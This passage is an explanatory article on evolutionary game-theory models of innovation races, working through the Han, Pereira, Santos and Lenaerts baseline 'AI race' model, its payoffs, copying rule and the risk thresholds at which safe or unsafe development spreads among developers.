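# Evolutionary game models of innovation races: how the length of a race changes safe and unsafe development

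## What is an innovation race, and how does evolutionary game theory study one?

An innovation race is a competition in which the first to complete a technology takes a large prize. Two pharmaceutical firms working on a drug for the same disease are in such a race. Before applying for approval, each could run one more trial to look for rare side effects, which would cost money and take, say, two years. The firm that reaches the market first gets the patent and most of the sales, so each firm improves its chance of winning by skipping the trial. If both skip it, neither gains an advantage over the other, and both risk releasing a dangerous drug and facing a recall and a lawsuit.

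Races of this kind are common, and one name may cover several of them. The "AI race" is hundreds of races, as The Conversation's *AI developers often ignore safety in the pursuit of a breakthrough* explains. Some research centres compete over marketing software and others over military hardware, and the rivals may be companies or countries.

Anyone who wants to regulate such a race has to know which way of working will spread among the developers, and whether it leaves them better off as a group. In *To Regulate or Not*, Han, Pereira, Santos and colleagues (2020) used evolutionary game theory to build a mathematical model of a race (the baseline model) and found that both answers depend on how long the race is likely to last. When the race is likely to be short, developers who ignore safety take over, often leaving the group worse off. When it is likely to be long, careful developers mostly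 prevail, though under some conditions the group would do better with more risk-taking.

### Two small games

Game theorists describe a contest like the one between the drug firms with a payoff matrix, a table of what one player earns for each combination of the two players' choices. Here, SAFE means developing with precautions and UNSAFE means skipping them. The numbers below come from *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation* (Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco, 2006), which used them for cooperation in general. In this example, they represent one firm's profit, in any unit.

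| The firm's choice | Rival is SAFE | Rival is UNSAFE |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 3 | 1 |
| UNSAFE | 4 | 2 |

The firm earns 1 more by being UNSAFE, whatever the rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 against a SAFE rival, and 2 instead of 1 against an UNSAFE one. The rival faces the same payoffs, so both choose UNSAFE and get 2, though each would have got 3 if both had been SAFE. This is the prisoner's dilemma, named after a story about two suspects. Each suspect does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but when both confess, they get longer sentences than if both had kept quiet.

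If we exchange the 3 and the 4, two SAFE firms earn 4 each, and a firm that rushes against a SAFE rival earns only 3, perhaps because doctors hold out for the better-tested drug. Against an UNSAFE rival, a SAFE firm still earns 1 and an UNSAFE firm still earns 2. Each firm now does best by matching its rival's choice. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together but only a hare alone, and who will each settle for the hare if they doubt the other.

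Such games are usually analysed using the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. The prisoner's dilemma has one, in which both firms choose UNSAFE. The stag hunt has two in which each firm makes a definite choice (both SAFE, or both UNSAFE), and the definition of equilibrium does not determine which one the firms will reach.

### Players who copy

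Classical game theory assumes that players reason and know that the others reason too. Traulsen and Hauert (2008), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, object that this leads to an endless regress even with two players, because A thinks about B, who is thinking about A, and so on. In 1973 John Maynard Smith and George Price, studying contests between animals, avoided this problem by replacing reasoning with reproduction. An animal inherits its way of fighting, the payoff is the effect on its number of offspring, and ways of fighting that lead to more offspring become common without any animal having to reason.

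The same mathematics can describe people if imitation takes the place of inheritance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* explains that the "evolution" may then be cultural, meaning a change in beliefs and norms over time, and that the theory's assumptions about rationality often suit social systems better than the traditional ones do. In both biological and cultural evolution, a strategy's success depends on what everyone else is doing, which Han (2023), in *Evolutionary game theory*, treats as the field's defining feature. In the prisoner's dilemma above, the only UNSAFE firm in a SAFE industry earns 4, but it earns 2 once all the others have copied it.

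### How a strategy spreads

Evolutionary game theory replaces the two firms with a population of Z developers. Each has a strategy and earns the average of its payoffs against all the others. With 100 developers, half of them SAFE, and the payoffs from the prisoner's dilemma above, a SAFE developer faces 49 SAFE rivals and 50 UNSAFE ones, and averages (49 × 3 + 50 × 1)/99, or about 1.99. An UNSAFE developer averages (50 × 4 + 49 × 2)/99, or about 3.01.

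Next, one developer at random compares itself with another, also at random. It takes over the other's strategy with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−β × (the other's payoff − its own payoff))).

Traulsen and colleagues borrowed this formula from statistical physics, and modellers call it the Fermi rule, after Enrico Fermi. The selection intensity, β, sets how strongly payoffs affect copying. With β = 0.1, a developer copies a rival who earns 10 more with probability 0.73, an equally successful rival with probability 0.5, and a rival who earns 10 less with probability 0.27. When β is 0, payoffs have no effect and the probability is always 0.5, while at β = 1 a developer is almost certain to copy a rival who earns 10 more.

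Under this rule, developers sometimes copy a less successful rival. Traulsen and colleagues wanted that feature because in a small population a few such accidents can decide which strategy survives. *The Cooperation Ceiling* (2026) still lists the rule among the common ways to model an evolving population, and *The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (LaCroix and Mohseni, 2020) used it in a different model of cooperation over AI. LaCroix and Mohseni equate a very high β with players who always choose the best response to the current situation, but a player who copies can only adopt a strategy that somebody is already using.

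A particular value of β also means little without the scale of the payoffs, because only the product of β and the payoff difference enters the formula. A lead of 10 with β = 0.1 has the same effect as a lead of 1 with β = 1. In a race model β is an assumption, and experiments are needed to test whether real people copy in this way at all.

### Rare newcomers and long-run shares

If developers only copied each other, they would all eventually use the same strategy, and then nothing could change. Modellers therefore add mutation, in which a developer occasionally switches to a random strategy. They usually assume that mutations are so rare that each new strategy either dies out or takes over the whole population before the next mutation occurs. A complete takeover is called fixation.

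How likely is one? If payoffs do not matter, each of the Z developers has the same chance of being the one whose strategy everybody ends up with, so a newcomer's fixation probability is 1/Z, or 1% among 100 developers. That is the benchmark for everything else. Now let the newcomer's strategy earn v more than the old one, however many developers have adopted it. For this case Traulsen and Hauert give the fixation probability as

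(1 − exp(−βv)) / (1 − exp(−βvZ)).

With a lead of 10, β = 0.1 and 100 developers, the result is about 0.63. So a clearly better strategy still dies out more than a third of the time, typically because its only user copies another developer before anyone else adopts it.

In the prisoner's dilemma above, UNSAFE also has a constant lead, of about 1.02 in a population of 100. With β = 0.1, a single UNSAFE developer takes over a SAFE population with probability 0.097, almost ten times the benchmark, while a single SAFE developer takes over an UNSAFE population with probability about 4 in a million.

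These two numbers are enough to work out the long run. When mutation is rare, the population is almost always uniform, and it jumps from one uniform state to another only when a newcomer's strategy spreads to everyone. Fudenberg and Imhof (2006), in *Imitation Processes with Small Mutations*, proved that one can then ignore mixed populations and calculate the share of time spent in each uniform state, called the stationary distribution, from the mutation rates and fixation probabilities alone. With two strategies and equal mutation rates, the share of time that the population is all UNSAFE is the probability of the jump to UNSAFE divided by the sum of the two jump probabilities, which is 0.097/(0.097 + 0.000004), or more than 99.99%. With three strategies, as in the baseline model, the same method involves six possible jumps and a small set of equations. When a paper in this literature gives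 the "frequency" of unsafe behaviour, it usually means a long-run share of this kind.

According to Wu and colleagues (2012), in *How small are small mutation rates?*, a mutation rate below 1/(Z ln Z) is rare enough in most games. For Z = 100 developers, that is about 0.2%. The exception is a game in which the best reply to any strategy is the opposite one, so both strategies tend to persist. In that case the rate would have to be below roughly 4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, which is lower than in any real industry.

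The assumption that all mutations are equally likely is more questionable. Fudenberg and Imhof give an example with ten players and three strategies in which the second strategy has a long-run share of 6%. When they made only its users a hundred times less likely to switch by accident, its share rose to 87%. With fifty players, the same change had little effect. In *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation*, García and Traulsen (2012) revisited two well-known results about cooperation, allowing some switches to be less likely than others, and in both cases found less cooperation than under the standard assumption. Switches may also be unequally likely in innovation races, since a firm can close a safety department much faster than it can build one.

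### Risk dominance

When payoffs are complicated, calculating fixation probabilities requires a computer, but we can tell which of two is larger by adding payoffs. Strategy A is risk-dominant over strategy B if A's payoff against A plus A's payoff against B exceeds B's payoff against A plus B's payoff against B. In other words, A earns more than B when half the population plays each. Traulsen and Hauert show that in a large population under the Fermi rule, if A is risk-dominant, it is more likely to take over a population of B than B is to take over a population of A, at any selection intensity.

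In the prisoner's dilemma the sums are 4 + 2 = 6 for UNSAFE and 3 + 1 = 4 for SAFE, so UNSAFE is risk-dominant. In the stag hunt they are 3 + 2 = 5 and 4 + 1 = 5, a tie. If the stag hunt payoff for choosing UNSAFE against a SAFE rival rises from 3 to 3.5, UNSAFE becomes risk-dominant, by 5.5 to 5. UNSAFE then spreads, although each developer receives only 2 in an UNSAFE population and 4 in a SAFE one. Much of the work on innovation races consists of finding the conditions under which this happens, and modellers can calculate the exact boundaries of those conditions by comparing the sums.

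Risk dominance shows which of two probabilities is larger, but not how large either one is. A stag hunt has a tipping point, the share of SAFE developers above which SAFE earns more. With the original numbers, it is one half. Traulsen and Hauert show that if the tipping point is between one third and two thirds and selection is weak, a single newcomer of either type is less likely to take over than it would be by pure chance, which is 1/Z. An industry in that position can keep the habit it started with for a very long time, whether or not that habit is risk-dominant.

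### What the method assumes and what it gives up

The evolutionary approach requires a population, a copying rule, β and mutation, none of which equilibrium analysis needs, and each is open to challenge. It also assumes that developers can see what their rivals do and how well they do by it, which is a strong assumption because firms that cut corners would rather not disclose it. In return, it explains how a population arrives at a behaviour and provides a way to choose between equilibria when there are several.

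Evolutionary game models mainly leave out foresight: developers copy strategies that have succeeded, without looking ahead. A strategy may include a fixed response to a rival, such as "do what the other did last time", but developers don't adopt it by working out what the rival will do next. They also don't anticipate that a shortcut will lose its advantage once all the others take it too. The board of a drug company presumably does some of this thinking, and economists' models of patent races usually assume that firms do.

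The stationary distribution is an average over a great many takeovers in a population of development teams, which Han, for example, sets at 100. Many actual races happen only once and have a handful of serious entrants. It therefore seems safest to read the results as showing the direction and strength of competitive pressure, not as a forecast of what a given firm will do.

### Where the baseline model came from

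The baseline model comes from The Anh Han of Teesside University, Luís Moniz Pereira of Universidade Nova de Lisboa, Francisco C. Santos of Instituto Superior Técnico in Lisbon, and Tom Lenaerts of the Université Libre de Bruxelles and the Vrije Universiteit Brussel. They released a preprint in July 2019, and the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published the paper in November 2020, in a special track on AI and society. They call the model DSAIR, from a race for "domain supremacy through AI". They wrote about AI but meant the model to apply to other technologies too, including patents and drugs.

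Data on what Han and colleagues call an "alleged AI race" are hard to get, so they built a model to show what its dynamics might be. They leave open whether the race is real, but cite the Thomas theorem, a principle from sociology which holds that a situation people believe in can have real consequences. Firms that think they are racing may drop their precautions whether or not they have competitors. Han (2022), in *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory*, also gives a practical reason for modelling the race. Rules that are too strict can stifle useful inventions and rules that are too lax can allow harm, so a regulator needs some idea of how the competition works before choosing any.

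Anyone applying this model to a particular race still has to estimate the risks and gains of taking shortcuts. Han conceded in 2023 that those figures are usually not available early in a technology's development.

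## How does the baseline model work?

In the baseline model, two developers work towards the same technology over a series of rounds, and each chooses SAFE or UNSAFE in every round. UNSAFE work is cheaper and faster, but a developer that chooses it loses a round's income if somebody finds out, and a setback or disaster may wipe out everything it has earned.

The table lists the eight quantities that describe the race, with values for a worked example. Many of the papers on this model use the same values for B, b, c and s. These values are illustrative and were not measured in any industry.

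| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| W | Average number of rounds a SAFE developer needs to finish | 100 |
| ω | Probability, after each round, that another round follows | 0.99 |
| B | Prize for finishing first | 10,000 |
| b | Market income that the two developers share in each round | 4 |
| c | Cost of following safety precautions for one round | 1 |
| s | Speed of UNSAFE development, where SAFE speed is 1 | 1.5 |
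| p_r | Setback risk: probability that a developer who is always UNSAFE loses its gains | left open |
| p_fo | Detection probability: chance per round that somebody finds out about UNSAFE work | 0 |

### Rounds and speed

A round is a step in development, not a month or a year. Neither developer knows how many rounds the race will take. After each round, another follows with probability ω, so a race between two SAFE developers lasts W = 1/(1 − ω) rounds on average. With ω = 0.99, W is 100, but half of these races end within 69 rounds and one in ten lasts more than 229.

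Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, point out that with this rule they don't have to assume how much time a technology really needs. The preprint of *To Regulate or Not* has no ω and gives the race W rounds. The payoffs are the same because the formulas use only the average number of rounds.

The modellers left W open because surveys of AI experts had found that beliefs about the time-scale differed widely between fields and regions, and the model had to cover the full range of beliefs. Their standard examples are W = 100 for a short race and W = 1,000,000 for a long one.

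Precautions take time as well as money, since a developer may have to run extra tests or wait for an ethics committee. A SAFE developer completes one step per round, while an UNSAFE developer completes s steps. In a race of W = 100 steps with s = 1.5, a developer who is always UNSAFE finishes in W/s rounds, or about 67 instead of 100.

### Income and the prize

Developers earn money in two ways. The first is b, the income from products they sell along the way. A firm working on a driverless car, for example, can already sell driver-assistance systems. For a drug company, which can sell little before its drug is approved, b would be close to zero. The two developers split b in proportion to their speed. If one is SAFE and the other UNSAFE, the UNSAFE one gets s/(s + 1) of b and the SAFE one gets 1/(s + 1). With b = 4 and s = 1.5, the UNSAFE developer gets 2.4 and the SAFE one 1.6.

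The second is the prize, B, which goes to whoever finishes first, or is split equally if both finish together. B can include more than money. Han and colleagues mention that the winner of a vaccine race, such as the one for Covid-19, also gains political influence and reputation.

A developer who is even half a step behind at the end gets none of B. That may be roughly right for a patent, but it is less plausible for a market in which customers are willing to buy the second product to appear. Such a market should be modelled with a smaller B, since B represents the advantage of being first.

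How much the prize matters in a given round depends on B/W, the prize divided by the length of the race. In the example, B/W is 100, which is 25 times b, so this is a short race.

### Setbacks and detection

A setback wipes out a developer's entire payoff from the race, including the prize. A developer who is UNSAFE in every round has a setback with probability p_r, and the risk falls in proportion for one who is UNSAFE in only some rounds. If p_r is 0.6, a developer who is UNSAFE in half of the rounds has a risk of 0.3, and one who is never UNSAFE has no risk.

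The model uses one probability for all the ways a technology could go wrong, because there are many and nobody can predict them accurately. In the baseline, only the developer who took the shortcuts suffers if something goes wrong. The preprint of *To Regulate or Not* justifies this on the grounds that the threat is greater for the technology's creator, but it also analyses a variant in which rivals share the damage.

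The risk does not build up as the race goes on, because only the share of UNSAFE rounds counts. A developer who skips precautions in every round faces the same p_r whether the race lasts 67 rounds or 667,000. If each UNSAFE round instead carried its own 1% chance of disaster, the total risk would be about 49% after 67 rounds and more than 99% after 667. Anyone using the model to compare a short race with a long one should therefore ask whether the same p_r is reasonable for both.

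Detection is a milder penalty. In each round, a developer's UNSAFE work has probability p_fo of being detected. If it is, customers avoid the developer's product, and the developer earns nothing in that round. The rival gets all of b unless it is also caught. The detected developer keeps its progress, however, and can still win the prize.

### The payoffs in one round

With these rules, we can write down what a developer earns in a single round, leaving aside the prize and the setback risk.

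| The developer's choice | Rival is SAFE | Rival is UNSAFE |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE | b/2 − c | (1 − p_fo) × b/(s + 1) + p_fo × b − c |
| UNSAFE | (1 − p_fo) × sb/(s + 1) | (1 − p_fo²) × b/2 |

Two SAFE developers move at the same speed, so each gets half of b and pays c. When a SAFE developer faces an UNSAFE one, only the SAFE developer pays c. If nobody finds out that its rival is UNSAFE, the SAFE developer gets the smaller share, b/(s + 1), and the rival gets the rest. If somebody does find out, the SAFE developer gets all of b.

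When both developers are UNSAFE, each gets b/2 if neither is found out, which has probability (1 − p_fo)². A developer gets all of b if only its rival is found out, which has probability (1 − p_fo) × p_fo, and otherwise it gets nothing. On average, it gets (1 − p_fo²) × b/2.

*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) prints this entry without the square, as (1 − p_fo) × b/2, but derives the version with the square in the text just below the matrix. The version without the square would be correct if the two developers were always caught together. *To Regulate or Not* makes that assumption, for ease of calculation, in races with more than two developers. With b = 4 and p_fo = 0.5, the correct entry is 1.5 and the misprinted one is 1.

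In the example, p_fo is 0 and the four payoffs are as follows.

| The developer's choice | Rival is SAFE | Rival is UNSAFE |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 1 | 0.6 |
| UNSAFE | 2.4 | 2 |

As in the prisoner's dilemma, a developer earns more by being UNSAFE, whatever the rival does. Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, two UNSAFE developers also do better than two SAFE ones, earning 2 each instead of 1. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), who gave volunteers these same four payoffs in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, note that game theorists call such a game Deadlock. The only case for precautions comes from the setback risk, which applies to the race as a whole.

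Detection can also change the incentives in a round. With p_fo = 0.5, a SAFE developer earns 1 against a SAFE rival and 1.8 against an UNSAFE one, while an UNSAFE developer earns 1.2 against a SAFE rival and 1.5 against an UNSAFE one. Each developer would then do best in that round by choosing the opposite of its rival's choice.

### Three strategies

A race of 100 rounds allows an enormous number of plans, since a developer could choose differently in every round. The baseline model has three:

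- Always Safe (AS) developers are SAFE in every round.
- Always Unsafe (AU) developers are UNSAFE in every round.
- Conditionally Safe (CS) developers are SAFE in the first round and then do whatever the rival did in the round before.

CS is a version of tit-for-tat, a well-known strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. A tit-for-tat player cooperates until the other player stops cooperating, which makes exploitation less profitable. Earlier work had shown that such strategies help cooperation spread, and the modellers wanted to know whether the same would happen in a race. They also included CS because companies and countries seem to drop their own precautions when they see a rival pulling ahead.

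The preprint of *To Regulate or Not* notes that other strategies are possible but uses only three for simplicity. One omission that may matter is a fourth strategy, added by Fernández Domingos and Han, which starts UNSAFE and then copies the rival. Against an AS developer, it is UNSAFE exactly once, which puts it half a step ahead for the rest of the race, so it wins the prize with hardly any setback risk. The baseline model has no strategy that is UNSAFE only once against AS, so it may well overstate how well AS does.

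### The payoffs over a whole race

The next table combines the one-round payoffs with the prize and the setback risk. Each entry is the average payoff per round that the developer on the left earns against the rival at the top. Averaging per round means that a developer benefits from finishing early as well as from winning. The symbol π is a one-round payoff. The first letter after it is the developer's own choice and the second is the rival's, so π_SU is the payoff of a SAFE developer against an UNSAFE rival.

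| | Against AS | Against AU | Against CS |
|---|---|---|---|
| AS | B/(2W) + π_SS | π_SU | B/(2W) + π_SS |
| AU | (1 − p_r) × (sB/W + π_US) | (1 − p_r) × (sB/(2W) + π_UU) | (1 − p_r) × [sB/W + (s/W) × (π_US + (W/s − 1) × π_UU)] |
| CS | B/(2W) + π_SS | (s/W) × (π_SU + (W/s − 1) × π_UU) | B/(2W) + π_SS |

With the values from the example, this becomes:

| | Against AS | Against AU | Against CS |
|---|---|---|---|
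| AS | 51 | 0.6 | 51 |
| AU | 152.4 × (1 − p_r) | 77 × (1 − p_r) | 152.0 × (1 − p_r) |
| CS | 51 | 1.98 | 51 |

A CS developer facing an AS or CS rival always plays SAFE because its rival never plays UNSAFE. In all four pairings of AS and CS, both developers therefore finish together after 100 rounds and split the prize equally. Each averages 50 per round from its 5,000 share of the prize, plus the one-round payoff of 1.

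When an AS developer races an AU developer, the AU developer finishes after about 67 rounds and takes the whole prize, worth 150 per round. It also earns 2.4 per round in market income, for a total of 152.4. It loses all of this with probability p_r, so its expected payoff is 152.4 × (1 − p_r) per round. The AS developer gets only its market income minus the cost of precautions, which is 0.6 per round.

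When two AU players meet, both finish after 67 rounds and share the prize. Each player's half averages 75 per round, and an income of 2 per round brings the total to 77 before the setback risk.

**CS against AU.** The CS developer plays SAFE in the first round and earns 0.6. It then copies its rival and earns 2 per round, so it averages 1.98 over 67 rounds. It gets no share of the prize because it completes one step in the first round while its rival completes one and a half, and it stays half a step behind because both then move at the same speed. The AU developer earns 2.4 in the first round and 2 in each later round. With the prize, it averages 152.0 before accounting for the setback risk.

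The entry for CS against AU includes no setback risk, although CS is UNSAFE in all but one round. In later papers, including *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021), the risk depends on the winning team's shortcuts, and CS loses to AU.

In this example, the prize provides 150 of the 152.4 that an AU developer earns on average against AS. Against CS, which retaliates, that average falls only to 152.0, so the threat of retaliation that makes tit-for-tat effective elsewhere has very little effect here.

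Detection has just as little effect. If p_fo were 1, regulators or customers would catch the AU developer in every round. The developer would lose all its market income but still finish first, and its average payoff against AS would be 150 × (1 − p_r). A regulator who could delay a product or withhold approval would have far more influence. Han and colleagues leave p_fo out of their version of the model, arguing that the other quantities are enough to explain what happens in a short race.

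The setback risk, by contrast, can turn the Deadlock of the single round into a prisoner's dilemma. With p_r = 0.6, AU earns about 61.0 against AS and 30.8 against AU, while AS still earns 51 against AS and 0.6 against AU. Each developer now does better as AU whatever its rival does, but two AU developers earn less than the 51 each that two AS developers would earn. Fernández Domingos and Han find a similar reversal in their much smaller race, which has a prize of 100 and lasts nine rounds on average. Two AS developers in that race earn a total of 59 each and two AU developers earn 68 × (1 − p_r), so mutual safety earns more once p_r exceeds about 0.13.

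The probability that one developer copies another depends on these payoffs. If 99 of 100 developers are AS and one is AU, and p_r is again 0.6, the AU developer's average payoff is 61.0 and each AS developer's is about 50.5. With a selection intensity of β = 0.1, an AS developer that compares itself with the AU developer will switch to AU with probability 0.74.

### What the modellers simplified

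Han and his co-authors left out a good deal so that others could add features to the baseline one at a time. For example, both developers have the same resources. They pay the same c, reach the same s and compete for the same b, whether they represent a start-up or one of the world's largest companies. This lets us attribute any difference in their results to their choices about safety. It also removes some familiar features of real competition, such as a leader who can be careful without losing the lead. Cimpeanu and colleagues relax a related assumption, that every developer competes with every other, because some firms are active in many markets and others in only a few.

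In the model, developers can gain speed only by cutting corners. They cannot hire more engineers or buy better equipment, and a firm that saves c by being UNSAFE cannot invest the money to go faster. The modellers argue that compliance takes time and effort, which is hard to dispute for a clinical trial or an ethics review. But a software team that tests its work early may finish sooner than one that has to repair it later, which would make SAFE development faster. The model excludes this possibility because s is greater than 1 by definition.

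In the model, SAFE work never fails, but real careful firms also have accidents, and regulators sometimes withdraw drugs that passed every required trial. This simplification probably matters little. Suppose every developer, careful or not, had an additional 10% chance of losing everything. All nine payoffs in the table would then shrink by a tenth, so their ranking would stay the same. We can therefore read p_r as the extra risk from skipping precautions.

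A more troubling assumption is that nothing the developers do can change W, the number of steps in the race. An UNSAFE developer only gets through them faster. The preprint of *To Regulate or Not* lists this among the model's limitations and suggests that the discovery of unsafe work might lengthen the race for everyone, as might a loss of public trust in the technology, even if nobody had deliberately cut corners. After a fatal accident with a driverless car, for instance, a government might suspend all road tests, including those of careful firms. An UNSAFE developer would then slow down its rivals as well as itself, and the fixed speed advantage of s would overstate what it gains from its shortcuts.

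The model also treats each technology as the outcome of a single race. According to the same preprint, a very ambitious goal, such as an AI system with general human-like abilities, would probably require solving several separate problems, each with its own race and timescale. A developer might then be close to the finish in one race and far from it in another, so a single W could not describe its position.

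## Why does ignoring safety win when the prize is near?

A race is short when the prize divided by the number of rounds it takes to win (B/W) is far larger than the market income from a round (b). The papers on the model call this the early regime, and the worked example belongs to it.

"Short" therefore describes a ratio, not a length of time. Doubling the prize raises B/W as much as halving the number of rounds. A drug company's race, with b close to zero, can count as short even if it lasts fifteen years, as long as B/W is also far above c.

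In a short race, nearly everything a developer earns comes from the prize. This makes the model simple enough to solve by hand.

### When an all-safe population earns more

A population in which everyone is AS earns more than one in which everyone is AU if

B/(2W) + π_SS > (1 − p_r) × (sB/(2W) + π_UU).

The one-round payoffs, π_SS and π_UU, are tiny compared with B/(2W), so we can drop them:

B/(2W) > (1 − p_r) × sB/(2W).

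Dividing both sides by B/(2W) gives

1 > (1 − p_r) × s,

and rearranging gives the collective threshold:

p_r > 1 − 1/s.

With s = 1.5, the collective threshold is 0.33. An UNSAFE population collects prizes 1.5 times as fast as a SAFE one but keeps them only with probability 1 − p_r, so the losses outweigh the extra speed once p_r exceeds a third. "Collective" covers only the developers, because the calculation excludes payoffs to customers and bystanders.

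### When safe strategies spread

An all-safe population may earn more and still not last. To find out which strategy spreads, we compare the sums that define risk dominance. AS is risk-dominant over AU if

B/(2W) + π_SS + π_SU > (1 − p_r) × (sB/W + π_US + sB/(2W) + π_UU).

Dropping the one-round payoffs again leaves

B/(2W) > (1 − p_r) × 3sB/(2W),

which simplifies to

1 > (1 − p_r) × 3s,

and so to the selection threshold:

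p_r > 1 − 1/(3s).

With s = 1.5, this is 0.78. The threshold is the same for CS, whose one-round payoffs differ but also drop out.

The 3 in the formula comes from how the prize is divided. An AU developer wins the whole prize against an AS rival and half of it against another AU developer, for a total of 3/2. An AS developer wins half the prize against another AS developer and nothing against an AU rival, for a total of 1/2. AU therefore has a threefold advantage, not counting the benefit of finishing early.

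The winner-takes-all rule does more to spread UNSAFE behaviour than the size of the speed advantage does. Even if UNSAFE work is only 1% faster, an AU developer finishes a 100-step race about one round before an AS rival and takes the whole prize. The selection threshold is then 0.67, which means UNSAFE behaviour will spread unless it carries a two-in-three chance of ruin.

Both formulas are close approximations. If we keep the one-round payoffs from the worked example, the thresholds are 0.338 and 0.775 instead of 0.333 and 0.778. Even with W = 1,000, where B/W is only two and a half times b, the thresholds are 0.37 and 0.75.

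### Three zones

The two thresholds divide all short races into three zones:

- In the innovation zone, p_r is below 1 − 1/s. UNSAFE behaviour spreads, and it also gives the population the higher average payoff.
- In the dilemma zone, p_r is between 1 − 1/s and 1 − 1/(3s). UNSAFE behaviour spreads, although the population would earn more if everyone were SAFE.
- In the compliance zone, p_r is above 1 − 1/(3s). SAFE behaviour spreads, and it gives the population the higher average payoff.

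Where the zones lie depends only on s.

| Speed of UNSAFE development (s) | Dilemma zone begins at p_r = | Dilemma zone ends at p_r = |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.09 | 0.70 |
| 1.5 | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.89 |

A larger speed advantage shifts the dilemma zone towards higher risks and narrows it, since the zone's width is 2/(3s). Private and collective interests conflict over the widest range of risks when the speed advantage is small, because the population then gains little from rushing while the winner still gains the whole prize.

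*To Regulate or Not* checks these boundaries by calculating each strategy's long-run share in a population of 100 developers, with W = 100, s = 1.5, β = 0.1 and a detection probability of 0.5. At a setback risk of 0.6, in the dilemma zone, AU's share was 100%. At a risk of 0.9, in the compliance zone, AU's share was 0%, and AS and CS had 50% each.

The first result is so lopsided because, at a risk of 0.6, a single AU developer takes over an AS population with probability 0.64, calculated by the method described earlier, while a single AS developer has effectively no chance of taking over an AU population. At a risk of 0.9, AS and CS are evenly split because, without AU developers, both play SAFE in every round and earn the same, so only chance decides which is more common.

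The modellers found the same zones with β at 0.001 and 0.01. Cimpeanu and colleagues found them again with β = 1 when they simulated the copying in a population where everyone competes with everyone else. These checks confirm that the formulas describe the model correctly, but they are not evidence about real industries.

### Two different games in the dilemma zone

The modellers treat the dilemma zone as a single range, but a further calculation from their published payoff matrix shows that it contains two different games. What separates them is whether a developer can gain by being the only one to cut corners. A lone AU developer in a SAFE population earns less than the others if

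B/(2W) + π_SS > (1 − p_r) × (sB/W + π_US).

Without the one-round payoffs, this becomes 1 > (1 − p_r) × 2s, or

p_r > 1 − 1/(2s).

With s = 1.5, the boundary is 0.67. The next table shows what an AU developer earns on either side of it, using the values from the worked example. An AS developer earns 51 against AS and 0.6 against AU at every level of risk.

| Setback risk | AU against AS | AU against AU | Game | Zone |
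|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 121.9 | 61.6 | Deadlock | Innovation |
| 0.6 | 61.0 | 30.8 | Prisoner's dilemma | Dilemma |
| 0.7 | 45.7 | 23.1 | Stag hunt | Dilemma |
| 0.9 | 15.2 | 7.7 | Stag hunt | Compliance |

At a risk of 0.6, an industry where every firm follows safety precautions is unstable, because the first firm to ignore them raises its payoff from 51 to 61 and the others have a reason to copy it.

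At 0.7, the first firm to cut corners would see its payoff fall from 51 to 45.7, so an industry in which everyone is SAFE can persist. But it is fragile, because AS earns more than AU only while at least 81% of developers are SAFE. AU is risk-dominant, by 68.8 to 51.6, so over a long period chance events are far more likely to move the population from SAFE to UNSAFE than back.

A temporary rule might be enough to change such an industry in the stag hunt, because developers would have no reason to return to cutting corners once nearly all of them had become SAFE. In the prisoner's dilemma, they would return to it as soon as a regulator stopped enforcing the rule.

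The compliance zone is also a stag hunt, but one in which AS is risk-dominant. At a setback risk of 0.9, AS earns more than AU only when more than about 17% of developers are SAFE. A lone AS developer in an UNSAFE population loses every race and gets 0.6, while its rivals get 7.7 from each other. With the example's values, it earns less than its rivals until the setback risk reaches 0.992, so all-unsafe is a stable state over nearly the whole compliance zone.

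Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both eyes open*, describe a similar pattern in a version of the race with regulators. Only AU is an equilibrium at low risks, and only AS is at high enough risks. At risks in between, both may be equilibria, and they say that when both are, social learning selects the risk-dominant one.

That selection can take a very long time. With the simulation's values and a risk of 0.9, a single AS developer takes over an AU population with a probability of about 0.1%, a tenth of the probability under pure chance. With β = 1, the probability falls to about 1 in 10²⁰. The 0% share of AU in the compliance zone is an average over unlimited time, and an industry that starts out UNSAFE could stay that way for as long as the technology matters.

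### Why retaliation does not help

CS punishes UNSAFE rivals by copying them, but this doesn't stop the others from ignoring safety when the prize is near. In most models of repeated games it would, because the possibility of retaliation can make cooperation stable, which García and Traulsen call direct reciprocity.

Suppose the first prisoner's dilemma between the two drug firms lasts 100 rounds and the rival plays tit-for-tat. A firm that is always UNSAFE earns 4 in the first round and 2 in each of the other 99, an average of 2.02. A firm that is always SAFE averages 3. Retaliation works here because the UNSAFE firm exploits its rival for only one round and is then punished for 99.

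In a short race, AU exploits CS for a single round and gains a lead that CS can never close. CS stays half a step behind to the end and loses the prize, which is worth about 150 per round to the winner. CS can take away only part of AU's market income, less than half a unit per round.

Retaliation benefits CS slightly. CS earns about 2 per round against AU, while AS earns 0.6. The exact selection threshold is therefore lower for CS (0.769) than for AS (0.775), but the difference is too small to matter.

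Even that small benefit depends on CS being exempt from the setback risk and on detection being unlikely. If CS bore the risk in proportion to its UNSAFE rounds, its payoff against AU at p_r = 0.7 would fall back to about 0.6. At the simulation's detection probability of 0.5, retaliating reduces a developer's payoff from 1.8 to 1.5, because customers sometimes discover that it has developed unsafely too.

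In their work on incentives, Han and colleagues concluded that a conditional strategy neither changes the dynamics nor makes safe outcomes more likely, although most models of direct reciprocity suggest otherwise. This may not hold in every short race. Fernández Domingos and Han built a smaller evolutionary model of their experiment, in which B/W is only about 11, less than three times b. They included the strategy that starts UNSAFE and then copies the rival. AU did best when the setback risk was low, as in the baseline model, but at the highest risk CS dominated the population instead of sharing it equally with AS.

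### Why detection hardly matters and speed does

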